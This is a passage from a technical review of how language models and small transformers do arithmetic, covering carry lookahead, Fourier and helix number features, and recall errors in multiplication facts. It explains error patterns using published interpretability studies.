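A language model that writes the leading digit of a sum first has to know whether a carry will arrive from columns it has not yet written. Compare two sums:

4444 + 5555 = 9999

4445 + 5555 = 10000

Adding 1 to the last digit of the first number changes every digit of the answer and makes the answer longer.

The reason is that the digits in each of the other three columns add up to 9. A column's digit sum is the total of its digits before any carry arrives. A column with a digit sum of 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, one with 8 or less never does, and one with 9 does so only if it receives a carry. Whether a carry reaches a column therefore depends on the first digit sum to its right that is not 9. In random sums, one digit sum in ten is 9, so looking one column to the right settles 90% of carries, looking two columns settles 99%, and looking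 three settles 99.9%.

Suppose that a model looks a fixed number of columns ahead, works out each digit separately and assumes no carry when the columns it sees leave the question open. It will always get 4444 + 5555 right. Its answer to 4445 + 5555, written with five digits, depends on how far it looks:

| Columns ahead | Answer to 4445 + 5555 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 09990 |
| 1 | 09900 |
| 2 | 09000 |
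| 3 | 00000 |
| 4 | 10000 |

### Carry sub-tasks in small transformers

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It saw fewer than two million of the ten billion possible sums, so it could not have memorised the answers. They concluded that the network works out each middle digit of the answer from three pieces of information:

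1. the last digit of the digit sum in the same column;
2. whether the digit sum one column to the right is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less;
3. whether the digit sum two columns to the right is 10 or more.

Three heads each supply one piece, and the feedforward part combines them. The pieces have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, few enough for the network to store, though Quirke and Barez did not test this last step. When they replaced the output of the head for the same column with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing this to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the role of the same-column head, but testing on sums without carries cannot show what the other two do.

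To work out the carry into a column, a network of this kind uses only the next two columns to the right. It should solve 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one digit sum of 9, and fail on 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. Quirke and Barez report that they predicted this failure from their analysis and then found it. During training, the loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 but high and erratic on sums with longer chains of carries. A second network, with different starting weights and a different training method, had the same weakness.

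Quirke and Barez's table of final losses does not show the problem, however. The average loss is below 0.001 for sums in which a 9 passes on a carry, compared with 0.021 for sums without carries. They consider these averages uninformative because some types of sum are much more common than others.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the network is 99% accurate overall. This is consistent with looking two columns ahead, which would give 98.6% accuracy on random five-digit sums, while looking one column ahead would give only about 83%. But the paper also gives the network's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, which is what looking one column ahead would produce. Looking two columns ahead would produce 0001 (the correct answer is 1001). The example may be only an illustration, and a list of the network's actual wrong answers would show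 how many columns ahead it looks.

The follow-up study trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. Quirke and colleagues explain the networks' success at addition by a method that marks each column as "carry", "no carry" or, if its digits sum to 9, "uncertain". The first definite mark from the left decides the carry. The columns of 4445 + 5555 are uncertain, uncertain, uncertain and carry, so a carry reaches the front. In 4444 + 5555 the units column also sums to 9, but it is marked "no carry" because there is no column to its right.

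To help the networks learn long carry chains, the experimenters altered many training examples so that more columns added up to 9. In a one-layer network, these examples sped up training but did not lower the final loss, so the rarity of long chains was not the only obstacle. Adding attention heads did not lower the loss either. The smallest design that helped had two layers with three heads each. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a matching division of labour in two-layer networks, where the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and the second decides which columns receive a carry and adds it.

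Quirke and colleagues also intervened inside four of their networks. When they swapped internal activity between two sums so that only the deciding carry changed, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Swaps between sums with the same carry had no such effect. In a five-digit network, keeping only the 48 of 152 components they had identified preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in this way.

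### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested three open language models on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. They trained probes on the activity inside Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B just before each model wrote the first digit of a two-number sum. The probes recovered the first digit accurately, the second digit less well, and the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

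From this they proposed that the models look only one column ahead. Their rule adds the digits in the next column, finds the smallest and largest carry that column could produce, and picks one at random if the two differ. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the carry must be 1. In 147 + 255 = 402, they add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1, and the rule gives 3 or 4 as the first digit with equal probability.

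For two numbers, the rule leaves only one of the 19 possible digit sums, 9, undecided, so Baeumel and colleagues predict that it gets (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of first digits right. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation treats all digit sums as equally common. A sum of 9 is the most common, at one in ten, so the rule should score only 95% on random digits. Gemma did better than that, which suggests that it had some information about the units column.

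A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums, sorted by what happens to the carry. Both models reliably wrote the correct first digit when the tens column alone determined the carry, but struggled when the tens added up to 9, whether or not a carry arrived from the units. The errors fall where the rule predicts, which is stronger evidence for it than the overall accuracy.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers to add, whose sums take two tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts two columns away and passes through a column whose digits sum to 9. The model did well when the carry started in the next column. It therefore seems to look ahead only one digit, even though it reads whole tokens.

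When more than two numbers are added, carries can exceed 1, and more digit sums don't determine the carry on their own. For four numbers, these sums are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8%, or 85% on random digits. Mistral and Gemma followed the predicted decline closely, though they did somewhat worse than the rule on sums of eight to eleven numbers.

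Limited lookahead cannot explain this whole decline, because picking a carry at random ignores which carry is likelier. When four numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 7 produces a carry only if it receives a carry of 3, which happens about 4% of the time. A model that looked one column ahead and always picked the likelier carry would get about 94% of first digits right. Models that score close to the rule's prediction must therefore also be losing accuracy in some other way.

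### An approximate carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. This "carry potential" is the total of the digit sums to the right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. A random error in the model's estimate would be most likely to produce the wrong carry when the potential is close to a whole number.

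In a test of Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, error rates peaked near whole-number potentials and were lowest about halfway between them. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80). The fitted standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

On this account, lookahead weakens gradually with each column. One unit in the next column changes the potential by 0.1, but one unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01, well below the size of the error. For the first digit of the answer, the potential is 1.0000 for 4445 + 5555 and 0.9999 for 4444 + 5555, so the model could do no better than chance.

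The two accounts make different predictions for some sums. In 251 + 350, the tens add up to 10, so looking one column ahead determines the carry. But the potential is 1.01, and with an error of 0.05 the model would miss the carry about 42% of the time. In 259 + 349, the tens add up to 9, so the one-column rule can't determine the carry, but the potential is 1.08 and the model would be wrong only about 5% of the time. One way to compare the accounts in larger models would be to take the close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues collected and sort them by digit sum.

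### How the model lays out digit sums and carries

Wen and colleagues also examined the last layer of Qwen3-4B, where 2,560 numbers represent the digit the model is about to write. They plotted these representations with UMAP, which places similar ones close together on a flat map. The map has ten clusters, one for each digit. Within each cluster, the points form separate strands for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2.

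Columns with the same digit sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, a digit sum of 1 gives the digit 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. Most wrong answers lie between two clusters on such a path, as if the model represented the right digit sum but no definite carry. Distances in the original 2,560 dimensions show a similar pattern, so it is not an artifact of the two-dimensional map.

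At the fifth digit of the answer, where the researchers had balanced the carries, probes on the last layer gave these results:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the digit sum | 98.6% |
| The incoming carry | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

Two other results suggest that the digit sum is usually right when the carry is wrong. At this position, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by exactly 1, as expected if the carry were off by 1. Randomly chosen wrong digits would be off by 1 about a fifth of the time. Rebuilding each digit from a probe's digit sum and a probe's carry gave 86.7% correct digits. Using the true digit sum instead of the probe's raised this to 90.5%, and using the true carry instead of the probe's raised it to 96.0%.

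Wen and colleagues then used the probes to correct answers as the model wrote them. Their program replaced any digit that did not equal the estimated digit sum plus a plausible carry. A carry was plausible if it fitted a potential within 0.1 of the estimate. The table compares this method with a simpler one that replaces each digit with the output of a probe trained on the correct digits.

| Model | Whole sums right | With carry check | With simple replacement |
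|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 31.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (12-digit numbers) | 56.3% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

The share of correct individual digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6% in Qwen3-4B and from 72.9% to 84.9% in Gemma. Without the tolerance of 0.1, the program overruled too many correct digits, and Qwen3-4B got only 23.2% of whole sums right.

These corrections show that the last layer often contains information about the right answer when the model writes a wrong one. They are weaker evidence that the model stores a digit sum and a carry separately, since simple replacement uses neither and did better on two of the three models. The correction probes are small networks with two hidden layers, so they can compute quantities that the model never uses. However, these probes are not just reading the input digits, because probes on layers before the 24th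 of 36 found almost no information about the current digit.

The probe results also overlap, because the digit sum can be calculated from the digit the model writes and the carry that goes with it. The three high accuracies are therefore not three separate findings. On a set in which half the model's digits were wrong, a probe for the full digit sum was right 89.4% of the time. If all its mistakes were on the wrong half, its accuracy there would be about 79%, so we cannot assume that the probe recovers the digit sum in every error.

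The probes may also account for part of the carry's apparent weakness. The correction method gets the carry by rounding down the estimated potential, and in tests at the fifth digit this gave the right carry 92.1% of the time. A probe trained directly on the carry was right 96.8% of the time.

To test cause and effect, Wen and colleagues pushed the last-layer activity from the cluster for "4 with a carry of 1" towards the cluster for "5 with a carry of 2". The model switched from writing 4 to writing 5, and cases near the boundary needed a smaller push. But this direction changes both the carry and the written digit, so the push might work just by making 5 more likely. The swaps in Quirke and colleagues' small networks are more specific, because they changed the deciding carry and had controls with the same carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the full computation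 inside the model.

### Writing the digits in reverse

If the errors come from having to look ahead, they should disappear when a model writes the units digit first. For 4445 + 5555, the model would write 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. It can work out each carry from the previous column's digits and the answer digit it wrote there. If the previous column's digits sum to 9, that column produced a carry only if the model wrote 0 rather than 9. The model needs only two columns at a time, however long the numbers are.

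Dalton's finding that Olmo did much worse when it wrote sums from right to left does not refute this, since that order was probably unfamiliar to the model. A fair test would train the same network from scratch on each order and compare errors on chains of 9s. Quirke and colleagues cite work by McLeish and others in which transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on numbers written lowest digit first. Those networks also had special position encodings, so the order alone may not explain their success. Quirke and colleagues' own networks rarely fail with the leading digit first, so the usual order makes carries harder to learn but not impossible.

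### Multiplication, where order is not enough

Transformers can fail at multiplication even when they write the lowest digit first. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers using this digit order. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. A twelve-layer network did no better, although the paper cites earlier work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%.

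In the earlier example of 34 × 29 = 986, the units column passes on a carry of 3. The tens column is then 3 × 9 + 4 × 2 + 3 = 38, which gives 8 and another carry of 3. For longer numbers, the middle columns contain more products. With four-digit numbers, the digits behave as follows:

| Answer digit, from the right | Digit pairs in its column | Pairs that can affect it | Learned in ordinary training |
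|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | Early |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | Early |
| 3rd | 3 | 6 | Later |
| 4th | 4 | 10 | No |
| 5th | 3 | 13 | No |
| 6th | 2 | 15 | No |
| 7th | 1 | 16 | No |
| 8th | 0 | 16 | Early |

The number of pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because all 16 pairs can affect the eighth digit, which the network learned early. That digit is probably easy because the rough size of the product nearly determines it once the other seven are known, while the middle digits depend on exact totals.

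Reversing the digit order helps less in multiplication than in addition. Carries can be as large as 35, and the digit just written gives only the last digit of the previous column's total. The network has to recompute the rest of that total from many digit pairs or retrieve it from earlier positions.

Bai and colleagues compared this network with one of the same size that got every test product right. The successful network was first trained with written steps, which the experimenters removed a few at a time. Its first-layer attention heads combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieved the information needed. Changing one input digit affected the middle answer digits that should depend on it in the successful network, but many of these effects were missing in the failing one.

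The researchers then trained the failing design to predict the full total of each column, including the carry, as well as the answer digit. With this added target, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. It was therefore large enough to multiply, but ordinary training had not led it to the right method. The result does not show that only the carry was missing, because the column total also contains the answer digit.

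*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that writing numbers in a single row creates the long-range dependencies in multiplication, which needs only local steps when the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid. A network with 321 parameters is enough for the grid version. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the task does not require a large network. However, a language model that reads a product as ordinary text still has to find the matching digit pairs within a single row.

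## Periodic number features and the errors they leave

Models that write a sum one digit at a time tend to fail at carries, but a network that reads each number as a single token has no digit columns to carry between. Many such networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and add two numbers by adding their angles. Numbers far apart in value can be neighbours on this circle, so a small internal error may lead to an answer that is wrong by a large but predictable amount.

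### Adding angles

To add modulo p, a network can represent the number a by the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour turns the hand by 30 degrees. With k = 5, each hour would turn it by 150 degrees, and the hours round the face would read 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, because Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of such waves, much as the Walsh–Fourier expansion writes one as a sum of products of bits.

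Write w for 2πk/p. The coordinates of a + b follow from those of a and b by multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies these two numbers by the coordinates of c and adds the results:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The correct answer makes the angle zero and scores 1, the highest possible value. A network with several frequencies adds up one such term for each:

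score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score depends only on how far c is from the correct answer. Take p = 113 and the single frequency k = 5, which places the answers on a circle of 113 positions. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 45 too high or 45 too low, which is the same as 68 too high modulo 113. They lie one step from the correct answer on the circle, because 5 × 45 = 225 is one less than 2 × 113. They score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the correct answer. An answer that is off by 1 lies five steps away, so it scores lower.

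The table shows the five closest pairs of rivals at frequency 5 and what happens when the network also uses frequency 14. The last row shows the closest rival for the two frequencies together.

| Answer off by | Frequency 5 | Frequency 14 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 45 or 68 | 0.998 | −0.890 | 0.108 |
| 23 or 90 | 0.994 | 0.586 | 1.579 |
| 22 or 91 | 0.986 | −0.152 | 0.834 |
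| 46 or 67 | 0.975 | −0.314 | 0.661 |
| 1 or 112 | 0.962 | 0.712 | 1.674 |
| 24 or 89 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 1.911 |

If small random errors disturbed the scores of a network that used only frequency 5, its most common mistakes would be off by 45 in either direction. Any other single frequency would leave the same gap of 0.0015 between the correct answer and the next-highest score, because 113 is prime and some answer is always one step away on the circle. Only the size of the most common mistake would change. Adding the second frequency gives the answers that are off by 45 a low score and widens the gap to 0.089, nearly 60 times as much.

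### Five frequencies in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in small transformers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The trained network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful.

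If only one of these frequencies remained, the highest-scoring wrong answers would be off by 8 (for frequency 14), 42 (for 35), 11 (for 41), 35 (for 42) or 50 (for 52). Nanda and colleagues work through the first case. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. With all five frequencies at equal strength, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores about 2.6, compared with 5 for the correct answer, which leaves a large margin for noise.

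These offsets are still predictions, because the finished network made almost no mistakes, and the researchers measured the loss after removing frequencies but did not sort the wrong answers. Testing them would also require examining each training run separately, because four further runs from other random weights each used three or four frequencies, which differed between runs.

A network's errors during training don't reliably show whether the circles exist. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but generalised only after about 10,000, and the circular method was already forming in between. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five final frequencies in the scores, accuracy improved well before the complete network had learned to generalise. The remains of the memorised solution were masking a method that already partly worked, so the network's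 mistakes need not have followed the offsets above.

### A design that is weak for some pairs

Multiplying the coordinates of a and b is hard for a network that can only add them and then apply simple functions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that such networks use a different method. They call the multiplication method the Clock and the other method the Pizza, because the latter divides the inside of the circle into slices.

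The Pizza method starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b, which is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p)).

The first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on a − b. The second gives a direction that depends only on a + b. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre. The sums are 8 and 10, but the network can't distinguish them using the midpoint alone.

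The direction has half the angle of the sum, and it points the opposite way when the first factor is negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The resulting score is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the same for every candidate c, so it shrinks the gaps between candidates without changing their order. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, for which the factor never reaches zero but can be as small as 0.027. Pairs whose difference a − b gives that minimum are nearly 40 times as vulnerable to noise as pairs with a = b.

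They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. Both solved the task, so their errors could not distinguish the methods. They therefore damaged the networks by removing all but one circle from the number representations.

In the network with fixed attention, accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, but the network still answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly using one circle. In the ordinary network, accuracy did not depend on a − b but varied with a + b, which the simple Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, choosing an answer from the angle, becomes imprecise when only one circle is left.

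Comparing the formulas supports the same conclusion. When only one circle was left in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Networks can cover these weak spots by using several circles. The three main circles in the fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The formula gives the following factors at the differences where one of them is weakest:

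| a − b (modulo 59) | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or 33 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 or 49 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 or 57 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

At each of these differences, at least one other circle still gives a usable score. Keeping three circles instead of one raised accuracy from 32.8% to 91.4%. The ordinary network scored 100% with three circles.

The fixed-attention network also contained three companion circles. Each contributes roughly −cos(2πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is strongest for pairs that lie opposite each other on the main circle. The same term counts against the correct answer when a = b, so the companions can only supplement the main circles. By the end of training, accuracy was still 99.7% without them. Zhong and colleagues do not explain why this figure is so much higher than the 91.4% for three circles alone.

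### Revisions to the two designs

The Clock and the Pizza do not cover all networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles, and in deeper transformers the share was about 10%. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody has worked out a similar error prediction for those.

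A later study by Yip and others (2024), cited in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), describes the Pizza method's angle-doubling step as numerical integration. Many hidden units each respond to the midpoint from a different angle, and the next layer adds their outputs with suitable weights, as one estimates an area by adding thin strips. This is smoother than the earlier formula with two absolute values, but it should leave the dependence on a − b largely intact, because the midpoint's distance from the centre affects all the units together.

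*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the apparently different designs. It notes that earlier studies had found far fewer frequencies in one-layer transformers than in simple feedforward networks, which used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Errors are easier to predict in a network with three frequencies, which has a few weak spots that an experimenter can look for, than in one with fifty, which can lose several frequencies without any visible pattern in its errors.

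*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage. If that is right, the starting weights partly determine the typical error of a damaged network.

### Removing waves from a language model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic features in GPT-2-XL, even though circles seem less useful for ordinary addition, which has no wrap-around. They took this older language model, which has about 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, so that every number and answer was a single token. It then got 99.74% of the test sums right.

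The strongest short waves in the model's scores had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four repeat every 10 numbers, so together they can determine the last digit of the answer but cannot distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. With a wave of period 520, an answer that is off by 10 scores 0.007 below the correct one, and an answer that is off by 1 scores only 0.00007 below. The long waves therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the short waves determine the exact number within that range.

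Zhou and colleagues tested these roles separately. With only the wave of period 2 left, the model still predicted whether the sum was odd or even with 99.59% accuracy. With only the wave of period 520, about 96.5% of its answers were wrong, but they formed a bell-shaped distribution around the correct sum.

The researchers then removed either all the short waves (periods up to about 10) or all the long ones from the attention layers, the feedforward layers or both:

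| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feedforward only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers closely matched the prediction. Removing long waves from the feedforward layers produced errors that were multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 and 100. Removing short waves from the attention layers produced only errors smaller than 6. These error patterns are better evidence than the accuracies alone, because any damage might have lowered accuracy, but few other kinds would have left the last digit correct.

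The intact model failed on only about nine of its 3,420 test sums, too few to show a pattern.

A model of the same design, trained on addition from scratch, developed no such short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct sum, so its errors resembled those of the pre-trained model without short waves. A smaller version, GPT-2, scored only 54% when trained from scratch. It scored 100% in all five runs when it was given the pre-trained model's number representations and these were kept fixed. The waves evidently come from ordinary text, and they make addition much easier to learn.

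### Answers that are wrong by ten

When language models with no special training in addition get a sum wrong, the answer also tends to be off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this in 93% of errors by GPT-J (an open model with six billion weights) and 73% of errors by Phi-2 when the prompt included four worked examples. Without examples, the share was 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If wrong answers were random numbers, only about 10% would be off by a multiple of 10.

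The researchers suggest that the closed models use similar waves. The models' errors alone are weak support for this, since any method that reliably gets the last digit right would produce them. For instance, a missed carry from the units column leaves the answer off by 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined this explanation in GPT-J. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers, and of those, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

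If missed carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, those answers should occur mainly when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. There were at least 440 such answers, so a large effect would have been easy to detect. The result rules out missed carries as the main cause, although they could still account for a small share.

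The researchers explain these errors by proposing that GPT-J represents the right sum but reads it out imprecisely. Its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. The scores also slope gently downwards as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common. This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers do not report removing the slope to check whether answers that were too high and too low became equally common.

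GPT-J's errors differ in this respect from those of Qwen3-4B, in which Wen and colleagues found that uncertain carries explained most wrong digits. An error of 1 in the tens digit and an error of 10 in the number give the same wrong answer, so the size of an error cannot show which cause produced it.

### A helix of numbers

The readout explanation depends on Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how models represent numbers. They describe a helix that combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each number has a position on every circle, and its position along the line represents its size. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix of their sum.

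They tested this by replacing GPT-J's internal activity for the first number with the activity that the helix formula predicts. At the layer where each replacement worked best, the helix raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity, 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions, and 3.1 for a polynomial in the number. The helix had no effect when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting it, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

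The line alone would be too imprecise. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the representations of 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), yet adding along that line gives the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. Small displacements along a line cause errors of one or two units, like those of Zhou and colleagues' model without short waves. The circles correct these small errors but occasionally introduce errors of exactly one full turn.

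The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. It also had a weaker effect for the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably also uses other methods. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Other researchers attribute the same sums to many separate neurons that act as heuristics.

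The two studies of waves also disagree about the roles of the attention and feedforward layers. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the attention layers mainly determined the last digit and the feedforward layers the approximate size. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the feedforward layers did most of the calculation for all the periods, while the attention layers mainly moved the numbers into place. Both findings may be correct, because Zhou and colleagues' model had received extra training on addition and GPT-J had not.

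Their lists of periods also differ, and each list depends partly on the analysis. In GPT-J, the wave of period 2 stands out when the researchers analyse the numbers from 0 to 359 but disappears when they extend the range to 360. They keep it because the replacement tests show that it matters. They include period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, a choice that leads to a rival account.

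### Digits or whole values

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argues that models represent each digit on its own circle. On this account, wrong answers are close to the correct one in their digits, but not necessarily in value. If the correct answer is 352, then 452 and 353 are equally close in their digits, although one is off by 100 and the other by 1.

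The two accounts describe the same circle with period 10 for the last digit, but different circles for the tens. On a circle with period 100, 39 and 40 are a hundredth of a turn apart, and 30 and 39 are nine hundredths apart. On a circle for the tens digit alone, 39 and 40 are a tenth of a turn apart, and 30 and 39 are at the same position.

Neither account fits all the error data without further assumptions. 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, so only 7% of its wrong answers had an incorrect last digit. If slips were equally likely in every digit, about a third of the wrong answers to three-digit sums would have one. A theory of separate digits must therefore explain why the last digit is wrong so much less often than the others.

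On the other hand, Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, that digit usually still had the correct parity. A wave of period 2 in the value of the whole number would help keep only the last digit's parity correct, so this finding better fits the idea that the model represents each digit separately. However, the finding comes from a different model and task.

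GPT-J's errors on sums between 100 and 109 would allow a direct comparison of the whole-value and digit accounts. If the correct answer is 105, a slip of one turn on the circle of period 10 gives 95 or 115. A slip of one place in the tens digit gives 115 or 195, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on a circle of digits. An answer of 95 would therefore support the whole-value account, and 195 the digit account. Of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums, 945 have answers in this range, so the errors they have already collected may be enough to decide between the two.

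## Memorised answers and competing heuristics

A network trained often enough on 6 × 4 = 24 can recall the answer without calculating it. When recall fails, the wrong answer should look different from one caused by a lost carry or an error of one turn on a circle. Adults who know their times tables by heart also make recall errors, and psychologists built networks to reproduce them decades before today's language models.

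### Confusions in the times tables

In 1985 Campbell and Graham found that adults under mild time pressure got 7.65% of simple products wrong. More than nine in ten of these errors fell into a few categories. The most informative is the operand error, an answer that would be right for another problem sharing one of the digits, such as 36 for 6 × 4 (the answer to 9 × 4). The other digit is usually off by no more than 2, as in 28 for 6 × 4 (the answer to 7 × 4). In another category, the wrong answer is 12, 16, 18, 24 or 36. In the tables from 2 to 9, these are the only products that come from two different pairs of digits (36 is both 4 × 9 and 6 × 6).

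The rate of operand errors should be compared with chance. The multiplication tables from 2 to 9 contain 31 different products, so 30 of them are wrong answers to 6 × 4, and 12 of those appear in the row for 6 or the row for 4. Someone who picked a wrong product at random would make an operand error on this problem 40% of the time.

*Memory for Multiplication Facts* treats recall as activation that spreads from the two digits to the products linked with them. Its multilayered network models adults' reaction times and error patterns. In the simplest version of spreading activation, for the problem 6 × 4, the digit 6 activates every multiple of 6 and the digit 4 every multiple of 4, so 12, 24 and 36 receive activation from both digits. The network needs further information to select 24, and a little noise can make it answer 12 or 36 instead.

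*Multiplication Number Facts* (1996) reviews three such models, including McCloskey and Lindemann's MATHNET (1992), alongside data from healthy people and patients with brain damage. *A Model for Associative Multiplication* also compares the types and frequency of its network's errors with those people make.

Small language models sometimes make the same mistakes. In Sato's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 42 to 1 × 21, which is the answer to 2 × 21. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 2 to 1 × 1, as if it had added. However, Qwen2.5-32B's answer of 1006 to 34 × 29 cannot come from recalling the answer to another problem in the table. It equals 2 × 503, and 503 is prime, so no two numbers below 100 have that product.

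### Common products and rare ones

A network should be better at recalling products that appear more often in its training data. Some early networks were trained on each fact in proportion to its frequency in children's textbooks. *Impact of pretraining term frequencies on few-shot numerical reasoning* (Razeghi and others, 2022) relates language models' arithmetic performance to the frequency of terms in their training text.

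Sato counted how often each of the 9,801 products of numbers up to 99 appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and calculated the rank correlation between these counts and whether the model answered correctly. The fourth column of the table gives the highest correlation possible with that number of errors, assuming no two products are equally common.

| Qwen2.5 model | Errors | Correlation with frequency | Highest possible | Errors off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
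|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4,412 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 1.5B | 2,360 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 78% |
| 3B | 2,032 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 76% |
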